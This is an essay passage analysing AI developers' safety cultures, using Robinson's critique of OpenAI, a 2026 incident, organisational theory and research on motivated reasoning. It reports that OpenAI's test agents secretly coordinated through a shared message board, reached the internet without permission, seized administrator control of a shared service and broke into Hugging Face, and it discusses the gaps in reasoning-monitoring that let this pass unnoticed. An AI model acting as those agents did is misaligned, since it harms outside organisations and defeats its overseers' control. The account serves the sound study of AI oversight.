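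His main criticism is that OpenAI releases systems first and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he attributes this to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", which he thinks comes naturally to people whose extreme confidence has made them successful. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he considers the mistakes of summer 2026 typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

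Robinson also thinks OpenAI lacked expertise from safety-critical industries. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, he writes that as far as he knows he never met a colleague with experience making aircraft fly safely or running a nuclear reactor. People in those industries assume that somebody will make a mistake. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box before a flight, an error that other checks should catch before anyone gets hurt. He wants AI developers to build in the same redundancy.

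OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It added that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Shortly before the essay appeared, the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The reply is a fair answer to the complaint that OpenAI never slows down but a poor one to the complaint about expertise, since a company can pause for weeks without hiring anyone who has run a dangerous plant.

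Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, conceded more than the company did. He said that the core of the critique was correct and that practices adequate for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. His agreement is some evidence for the critique, because he had little to gain from it.

Robinson recognises that his remedy has a limit. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment is "a science problem" and that nobody yet knows how to solve it. Aviation has safe habits because engineers understand why planes crash. A developer could copy those habits and still not know whether its model will behave when nobody is watching, so Robinson also asks for new science before companies build much more capable systems. thezvi, who is more worried about human extinction than Robinson, thinks even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough.

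OpenAI has faced complaints of this kind before. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Robinson stayed for more than two years after that, and his complaint is harder to dismiss as a quarrel over one team's share of resources.

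### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI uses the term *iterative deployment* for releasing systems early and learning from how people use them. Robinson told WBOI that it worked well for chatbots. He objects to using it for agents, which act in the world on their own.

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind the 2019 work on cooperation, went further and said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it may have made sense in the days of GPT-3, a model from 2020. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon told him not to regret it, because it had been a "massive success". Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale up much further, the industry will have learned that through iterative deployment.

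Brundage replied that he has no regrets if the phrase means getting some real-world experience instead of holding a model back forever. He objects to companies shipping a product with flaws they already know about, when doing so teaches them nothing and only gets the product out sooner. He thinks the phrase gave people licence to be sloppy.

An early release is useful as an experiment if the developer doesn't know what will happen, will notice when something goes wrong, and can undo the damage. A chatbot that gives odd advice about cooking generally meets all three conditions. An agent that can break into other companies' computers may fail the last two. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Altman has argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. Most people accept that trade-off with cars. But the argument covers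 harms that a society can absorb and learn from, and Robinson is most worried about an irreversible loss of control.

Roon's defence also has a gap. A company can learn that something is dangerous from an accident, but it could sometimes have learned the same thing from a near miss, with less harm. The Hugging Face attack can help show whether OpenAI was good at learning from near misses.

### Eight weeks before OpenAI understood

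The attack came from a test, so it isn't evidence against early release as such. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and most of the damage came from a research model that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many left each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident.

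| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response that stopped the behaviour |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took the service offline and closed the routes they knew about; tests resumed on 7 July |
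| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | They began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what it was dealing with. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's next alert came eight days later, after Hugging Face had already told the public about the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

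These events closely fit Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy. Staff had come across the message board at least twice by the end of June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or recognize the importance of agents communicating with each other. They treated the problem as a security fault in a piece of software. If they had known that the agents had been cooperating for weeks, they might have asked whether closing one route would lead the agents to look for another, as it did.

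In Westrum's terms, this looks bureaucratic. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone punished the team that noticed the problem in May, but what the team knew didn't reach the people who needed it.

Normalisation of deviance is harder to establish. Models cheat on tests so often that OpenAI calls it a common problem, and staff who were used to seeing this may have taken the June activity for another case of it. But the company hasn't explained why its on-call staff let the run continue. They may have expected the barriers to hold, or been unsure whether they had the authority to stop it.

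OpenAI also did not run its monitors on the tests in question. These programs read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag anything alarming, and they covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened.

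The gap arose from an assumption that internal tests needed less protection than products. Testers had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, since these would hide what it can do. But a monitor that only alerts staff needn't affect a model's score, and the danger of testing an unrestrained model is a reason to watch it more closely. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the barriers around the agents, and it seems to have relied heavily on them.

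Perrow would probably have focused on how the systems were connected and how fast the incident moved. OpenAI had installed the shared service partly to reduce direct contact with the internet, but the service connected agents that were supposed to be kept apart. The agents went from a foothold on one Hugging Face machine to high-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. With a better reporting culture, people could have stopped the test in June. It is less likely that they could have intervened during those 13 hours, however good their habits.

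The strongest support for the culture view is that OpenAI had much less to lose by stopping the run in June than by letting it continue. Stopping would have meant losing some test results. After the attack, the company paused part of its training, moved staff onto security and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it describes as a significant cost. Suppose that stopping a test costs $1 million and an incident like this one costs $200 million. Stopping then makes financial sense whenever the chance of such an incident is above 0.5%, so responders could stop 199 harmless tests for every dangerous one and still break even. These figures are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different for OpenAI's choice to have served its own interest. Competition explains the decision poorly, because interrupting a test would not have let a rival overtake the company.

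OpenAI's new rules suggest that it drew a similar conclusion. They set out when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof on Thiokol's engineers, who failed to stop the launch because they had to show that it was unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security specialists still wanted to know what standards and governance the whole industry should adopt.

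Nearly all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI itself. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work, which gives some idea of how much activity the company had failed to notice. But the investigators studied the agents' behaviour rather than what people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI also asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review excluded the missed warnings in May and June.

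### Whether culture predicts accidents

Single disasters can't show that culture matters in general, because badly run organisations that avoid disaster by luck are rarely studied. Psychologists have tried to measure the connection by asking workers how seriously they think their workplace takes safety, known as its *safety climate*, and comparing the answers with accident records.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many such studies. The correlation between a work group's shared view of its climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, the strongest of any factor in the analysis, which means that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents. If both measures followed a bell curve, a group with a worse climate than most would have about a 63% chance of having more accidents than most, compared with 50% if the two were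 unrelated. For an individual worker's own view of the climate, the correlation was only −0.14, and the equivalent chance is 54%. A group's culture is therefore a useful warning sign, but plenty of groups with poor habits have few accidents.

Injuries may also affect safety climate, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their employer's attention to safety. Beus and colleagues (2010) found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. They also found that, of the various parts of climate, management's perceived commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably, which gives some support to the view that leaders matter.

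Dov Zohar's *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (2000) avoids part of this problem. He surveyed 53 work groups at one manufacturing company and recorded minor injuries over the next five months. Groups with a better safety climate later had fewer injuries, even after he allowed for how risky their jobs were. Two years later he published an experiment in which supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell in their groups but not in the others.

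These workers were not building AI models, and habits that prevent minor injuries may not prevent catastrophes. In 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were under control. An AI developer could make the same error if it treated a drop in rude or inaccurate chatbot answers as a sign that its agents were safe.

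### Whether culture is only incentives at one remove

Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that culture decides anything. They argue that companies reward speed because investors and customers do, and that employees learn what their employer rewards. Perrow made a similar objection to Vaughan's book, which he thought substituted culture for power. The Rogers commission had already found that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. On that account, the engineers' information reached the people making the decision, who had a commercial reason to set it aside.

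Culture may also come from the leader. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman telling *The New Yorker* that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. Westrum would expect employees to notice such a preference and act on it. If they do, a leader who hears little bad news has partly chosen not to hear it, and replacing that leader might do more good than any new reporting procedure.

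Zohar's results answer the stronger form of this objection well. All 53 groups worked for the same company, with the same customers and owners, yet they differed in climate and then in injuries, so something more local than the company's incentives must have made the difference. OpenAI's response in June is another example, since the company's commercial interests favoured stopping the run. Incentives probably explain why a developer is in a hurry, but not why news of the message board failed to reach the right people, because a company in a hurry has as much reason as any other to want to know that its agents are attacking its own systems.

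Developers under similar pressure can also have different cultures. One commentator, thezvi, has the impression that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that the effect is noticeable when talking with its technical staff. But thezvi has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they are better at running things than their rivals, and notes that Anthropic and another developer both keep reporting misaligned behaviour by their models.

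### Whether culture can explain anything

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. Large organisations produce warnings every day. Most come to nothing, but people who know the outcome can pick out the ones that mattered. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the on-call staff's advice in June might have seemed like good judgement about a noisy alarm. No evidence could disprove a theory that counts every disaster as proof of bad culture and every quiet year as proof of good culture.

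Defenders sometimes answer by citing the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan had described that pattern in print seven years earlier. The repetition is striking but not quite an independent test, because the investigators consulted Vaughan and she helped write their report.

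A better answer is to specify the signs of a poor culture in advance, as Zohar did when he measured climate before counting injuries. At an AI developer, these could include how often staff stop a run on a doubtful alert, how long a near miss takes to reach someone who can act on it, and whether the company restarts work before it understands what happened. OpenAI's 30-minute rule should leave records that could be used to measure the first, though outsiders may have trouble seeing them. By these measures OpenAI did badly between May and July 2026, and it could do well or badly in the months after its reforms. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson also cited a more recent incident, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

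The theory is less able to explain cases where warnings reach the top. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time before he resigned, so they evidently knew what he thought. Robinson wrote the safety reports that accompanied the company's launches. Vaughan can explain why NASA's senior officials never heard about the engineers' objections, but Altman and his colleagues had heard many of the objections to their approach and weren't persuaded.

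## The view that leaders believe what suits them

People who hold this view think that when a leader hears a warning and isn't persuaded, the leader's own stake is often the reason. The head of a frontier developer may have billions of dollars in shares, a reputation that rests on the technology and thousands of staff to pay, and so has a lot to lose by concluding that the technology is too dangerous to build. On this view, most such leaders sincerely come to believe that the danger is smaller than it is or that their own company can handle it, rather than seeing the danger clearly and pressing on anyway.

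In the rule for when delay is worthwhile, a large loss from waiting (C) lowers the leader's estimate of what waiting would achieve (Δp). A leader who would lose $5 billion by waiting has more reason than one who would lose $5 million to look for evidence that waiting would achieve nothing. Better information may not close the resulting perception gap, because the leader will judge the new information in the same way as the old.

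Frontier AI makes it unusually easy for leaders to believe what suits them. An engineer who hopes that a beam is strong enough will soon see the result of a load test. The head of an AI developer can choose among serious people's estimates of catastrophic risk, which range from almost zero to near certainty, and may wait years to learn who was right. Confidence attracts investors and recruits much sooner than that.

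### Motivated reasoning

In *Groupthink*, the economist Bénabou (2013) reviews experiments on *motivated reasoning*, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In two of them, researchers gave people repeated, objective evidence about how they ranked on an IQ test and paid them for accurate estimates of their rank. People adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and closer to the correct amount after good news. Some then paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when ranks were random.

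A financial stake can also bias people's predictions. In another experiment, researchers assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. Professional fund managers show a similar bias, although they also have a financial reason to be right. They traded more actively after a good year, a sign of greater confidence in their own judgement, but hardly cut back after a bad one.

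### Who joins and who stays

A company can also end up with overconfident leaders when nobody has deceived themselves. Suppose 100 equally able researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe honestly and without bias. Their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and the right answer is 10%. If everyone with an estimate above 10% refuses to join the company, the average inside it is 5%, half the true risk, and the company would promote its leaders from this group. The average would fall further if the most worried employees resigned.

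Selection calls for a different remedy from motivated reasoning. Changing how a company pays its leaders might alter beliefs that their pay had shaped, but not beliefs they already held when they joined. A company with a selection problem would do better to hire sceptics or give outsiders a say in its decisions.

Not all developers fit the simple version of this view. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but people at Anthropic understood them well, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This is one person's impression, but Anthropic clearly employs many people who think the risk is high. It may instead lose those who see a high risk as a reason not to build. For example, two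 researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but only the one who thinks a careful developer lowers it would apply.

### The belief that someone worse would lead

Coxon says Anthropic's staff carry on because they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Someone can believe this and still think AI is extremely dangerous.

Suppose a leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if their own company builds the most powerful AI first and 20% if a rival does, and that the two companies are equally likely to be first. The overall risk is then 15%. Delaying for safety work would cut the risk to 8% if the leader's company still came first, but would reduce its chance of coming first to 25%. The overall risk would rise to 17%, so by the leader's estimates the delay would make the world more dangerous.

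Suppose the rival's true figure is 12%. The overall risk is then 11% whether the company waits or not, and if the rival's figure is any lower, waiting is better. The right decision depends on how the two companies compare, and the leader can be right that AI is dangerous but still get that comparison wrong.

Leaders can easily misjudge in their own favour how their company's safety compares with its rivals', because they know their own precautions in detail but know their rivals' mainly from published policies, accidents and gossip. If the leaders of two companies each think the other is twice as dangerous, at least one of them is mistaken. A particular leader may still be right that it is safer for their company to keep developing AI, since some developers are less careful than others and wouldn't stop just because one company did.

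A leader who sincerely believes that rivals are reckless should want someone to be able to restrain them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, called them well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom", but he wanted them to push harder for legally binding commitments.

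Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits this less well. Wiblin argues that even a company that had completely solved alignment would need somebody to stop its more reckless rivals, yet the draft made stopping any developer very hard. Fear of interference by a hostile government seems to have shaped the draft more than fear of rivals did.

### How denial spreads

Bénabou's own contribution is a model of when wishful thinking spreads through a group. Each member chooses whether to push ahead with a shared project (x = 1) or hold back (x = 0), and X is the average choice of their colleagues. Each member eventually gets

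outcome = v × (a × x + (1 − a) × X)

where v is the value of the project and a is the share of the outcome that depends on the member's own choice. If a is small, colleagues' decisions matter far more to the member than the member's own. Pushing ahead also costs k in effort. While members wait for the outcome they feel hope or dread about it, and the model gives those feelings a weight of h. Leaving out discounting, a member's total payoff is

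−k × x + h × (the outcome the member expects) + outcome

Everyone hears the same news about v. When the news is bad, a member can accept it and hold back, or suppress it by explaining it away and later remembering the prospects as good. Suppressing bad news gives the member hope but also leads them to push ahead with a bad project. People in the model know their own habits, so someone who always suppresses bad news and remembers the prospects as good will think good prospects only as likely as they seemed before any news arrived.

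These numbers are invented but meet the model's conditions. The project is worth 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and good news has an 80% chance. A fifth of each member's outcome depends on their own choice (a = 0.2), effort costs 1 and feelings have a weight of 0.25. After bad news, a member's payoffs are:

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| The member faces it | 0 | −10 |
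| The member suppresses it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If everyone accepts the bad news, nobody goes ahead or loses anything. A member who alone ignored it would lose 1 in effort and 2 from their own mistake, and gain 2.5 from hope. The total loss of 3 exceeds the gain, so everyone stays realistic.

If the colleagues suppress the news, they do 8 units of damage to the member whatever the member believes. Facing the news adds dread, which takes away another 2 and leaves the member with −10. Suppressing it takes away 3 in effort and further damage but replaces the dread with hope worth 1.5, which leaves the member with −9.5, so the member joins in. Every member ends up with −9.5, when all of them would have had 0 if they had faced the news together.

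Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Members look away from bad news because their colleagues' mistakes have made the truth more painful. They have all heard the same news, so they aren't copying colleagues they think know more. The effect reverses when the worst case is mild and pushing ahead still does some good, because a colleague's overconfidence then makes bad news easier to face. Bénabou therefore thinks the optimism that helps a young company get started can become dangerous once the company takes on projects that could end in disaster.

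To see how denial passes from leaders to subordinates, suppose that four-fifths of an employee's outcome depends on the chief executive alone. The employee's payoffs are the same as before, so the employee will face the news or suppress it, whichever the chief executive does. The employee has much less influence on the chief executive, who loses little from one employee's overconfidence. An executive therefore doesn't need to order anyone to be optimistic, and replacing the chief executive could change what many employees believe.

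The model also implies that liability can discourage or encourage denial, depending on whether people can avoid the penalty through their own choices. In the example, a penalty of 1 on each member who pushes ahead after bad news would make suppressing the news worse than realism even when all their colleagues suppress it, so the denial would collapse. A penalty of 1 on everyone, regardless of their own choice, would instead raise the advantage of suppression from 0.5 to 0.7, because members would have one more thing to dread. Making a whole company pay for an accident could therefore make the chief executive, whose decisions affect the bill, more realistic about the risk, while giving junior staff another reason not to think about it.

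The model shows how denial could spread, but it assumes that people can suppress bad news. Bénabou acknowledges that when he wrote, no one had formally studied motivated beliefs at the level of a whole firm. His case studies are suggestive. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money although they could have.

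### What mortgage managers did with their own money

The financial crisis of 2008 allowed a better test. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them, a practice called securitisation, and the securities lost much of their value when house prices fell. The bankers might have known that a crash was coming and sold the securities anyway for the bonuses, or they might have believed in what they were selling. They would have behaved much the same at work in either case.

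Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, separated managers' beliefs from their incentives by examining the homes they bought for themselves. A bonus might tempt a manager to sell bad mortgages to strangers, but it is no reason to buy an overpriced house. Cheng and colleagues studied homes rather than shares in the managers' own employers because loyalty can affect who holds such shares.

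They drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their property deals through public records. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, so comparing the managers with them partly accounts for the managers' bonuses.

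If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Instead, they made more of these purchases than either other group, and the differences during the boom were largest in 2005.

| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and moves to dearer homes in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
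| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Gain from property deals in 2000–2010, compared with simply keeping the homes owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues estimated that the managers' trading results were 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Managers whose firms issued the securities did about six points worse than managers whose firms invested in them, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had secretly known about the risks. The managers also borrowed about as much against their homes as the analysts did, so they don't seem to have been leaving the risk with their lenders.

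The study has gaps. Some managers may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show. The difference between managers and analysts at the same 19 firms was clear in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007 but not in 2004–2005. The study also doesn't establish why the managers failed to see the crash coming. Their work may have shaped their beliefs, people who already trusted the housing market may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance, or perhaps nobody could reasonably have known.

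Even so, their job was to understand mortgage risk, and many invested their own money based on a mistaken view of it. Expertise and a personal stake in being right evidently don't guarantee sound judgement.

### An equivalent test for AI developers

A similar study of AI developers would need a private choice that depends on what someone believes about AI but not on what their job rewards. A bet on human extinction is a poor test, because nobody would be left to collect. Shareholdings are also hard to interpret, since a worried employee might sell their shares or might keep them to give away later. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, but nobody can offer him that trade, so his statement can't be tested this way.

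Smaller and nearer dangers would make a better test. Researchers could find out whether executives let their company's agents control their own bank accounts and email, and compare their choices with those of academic AI researchers and well-paid engineers at other software firms. Retirement savings would be less informative, because someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has as little reason to save as someone who expects a catastrophe.

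Forecasts would probably be the best evidence. A developer could ask staff privately how likely certain events are in the next six months, such as an agent escaping from a test, and later score their answers against what happened. If stakes shape beliefs, employees with large shareholdings should be more optimistic than colleagues who have seen the same evidence but own little. Following the same people over time could also show whether shares influence beliefs or worried staff leave. If someone's estimate of a risk jumps after they sell their shares, the shares were probably influencing it. If it was high for months before they resigned, the company has a selection problem, because worried staff are leaving.

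### Leaders who say the risk is high

Many leaders say openly that AI might be catastrophic, which is the obvious objection to this view. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). Two years later he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He described the outcome differently each time, so the higher figure may not mean he had become more worried.

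Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI destroying the world as high as 20%, and that Google's Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Opinions vary even more outside the largest developers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a figure of 99.99% from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The numbers are hard to compare because some of these people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

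After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that people had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time important staff who stayed endorsed the warning. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If he is right, Anthropic's staff aren't picking up denial from the people at the top, at least about the overall danger.

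Some people think these warnings are advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. But Coxon, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), said executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Amodei's figures also go back to 2023, well before the expected listing.

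But a belief can be both sincere and good for business. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the remedies in an essay by Amodei matched Anthropic's position in the market, and that he often cited the "constitution" the company had written for Claude, but it didn't accuse him of insincerity. Leaders of a company that markets itself as cautious may find it convenient to believe that AI is very dangerous and that their own methods are the answer. Motivated reasoning therefore doesn't always produce low estimates of risk.

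### Whether people who say this can be in denial

In Bénabou's model, a person in denial suppresses bad news and acts as if it had never arrived. Someone who publicly puts the chance of disaster at 25% has not suppressed it. On the simplest reading, Amodei and Hubinger understand the danger and carry on for reasons they can state, and competition explains their behaviour better than self-deception does. They would also die in the catastrophe they describe, and no amount of money would compensate them for that.

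The last point is weaker than it looks, because in the worked example bad news meant a loss of 10, but only 2 of that came from a member's own choice. A false belief therefore did little harm to the member who held it, even though it was ruinous when the whole group shared it. Leaders who think that rivals will build powerful AI regardless of what they themselves do are in a similar position. Facing the danger would frighten them and, in their view, do little to reduce the danger. Believing that someone worse would otherwise lead makes other comforting beliefs easier to hold. Bénabou also finds that worse news can push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied.

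A leader can also state a probability of catastrophe without letting it affect practical decisions. They could accept Amodei's 25% for AI as a whole and still put Δp near zero for every release, always believing that the real danger is a model or two ahead. Hubinger calls the risk from current models "low" and worries about what they may lead to. He may well be right, but a developer that was gradually persuading itself to accept too much risk would say the same thing until quite late. Pichai's optimism has a similar weakness. He expects humanity to rally as the danger grows, and that reasoning could justify staying calm at any level of risk.

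In the IQ experiments, people misjudged evidence about their own ability but not about a random ranking, so leaders may judge the danger of AI more reliably than their own company's fitness to build it. Their public statements make it hard to believe that Anthropic's senior people don't see the general danger. The statements are much weaker evidence on whether those people overrate Anthropic, although Hubinger's admission that it has no plan for superintelligence is unflattering to the company.

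Like the culture view, this view needs predictions that could turn out false. Without them, its defenders can count a leader's low estimate of risk as denial and a high estimate as a subtler kind of denial. If the view is right, leaders should at least rate their own safeguards higher than informed outsiders do, and rate their rivals' safeguards lower than those outsiders do. An assessor with access to two competing developers could check both predictions.

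## What developers did when safety was costly

Leaders can talk about risk without giving much up, so decisions that cost a company money or slowed it down are a better test of the five explanations. The table lists the main ones from 2022 to the end of November 2026. It includes promises that companies later dropped, because a company that drops a promise to wait is also deciding how much waiting is worth. "Exposure" means that the public had learned of a serious incident involving the company's models. The last column covers only public requests. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

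| Date | Decision | Cost, as far as known | Who decided | Before or after exposure | Did the company ask rivals to match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic holds back its first Claude chatbot | Perhaps billions of dollars, in hindsight | Dario Amodei | Before | No |
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands a team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power | None; it ended an unmet promise | OpenAI's leaders | Before | No |
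| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | None; it avoids a possible future cost | Anthropic's leaders | Before | No |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Part of a lead of several months | Anthropic's leaders | Before | No |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic's leaders | After | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI's leaders | After | Not at first |
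| By mid-September 2026 | Meta delays a Muse model | Unknown | Meta's leaders | Announced after | No |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No fixed end, and one abandoned model | OpenAI's leaders | After | It discussed a joint pause with rivals |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | OpenAI's leaders | After, but its own tests found the fault | No |
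| 30 November 2026 (announced) | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Anthropic's leaders | After, but Anthropic says no incident prompted it | It asked for a law to slow everyone |
| 30 November 2026 (announced) | Anthropic holds back some releases and tries a 14-day wait before new models help to build their successors | 14 days per model; no fixed end for the releases | Anthropic's leaders | After | It asked for a law with a longer wait |

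### A chatbot held back and a pledge withdrawn

Anthropic had about 50 staff when it finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it, including a race to build more dangerous systems, and chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

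Outside pressure does not explain this decision well. There had been no accident, no law required a delay, and few customers knew there was anything to wait for. But the figure of billions comes from hindsight, since nobody yet knew how much the public would want a chatbot. If Amodei had seen a one in 20 chance that waiting would cost the company $10 billion, the expected cost would have been $500 million. He told TIME that he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

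Anthropic later made this kind of restraint a rule. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar commitments.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional pledge to pause development when safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which only a team that is well ahead can reasonably choose complete safety. Because American developers are so close together, the condition may seldom require Anthropic to pause.

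Anthropic continued to restrict models after the February change. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous post hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company withheld Mythos Preview in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The post cites Reuters for Amodei's claim that holding back the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. If he is right, the company gave up part of its lead soon after withdrawing the promise that might have required it to do so. The February change gave its leaders more choice about whether to restrict models.

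### Four companies with similar accidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers searched their own records and found similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August it emerged that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test. After questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

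Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI described a narrower pause in *Path to Astra*. It said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

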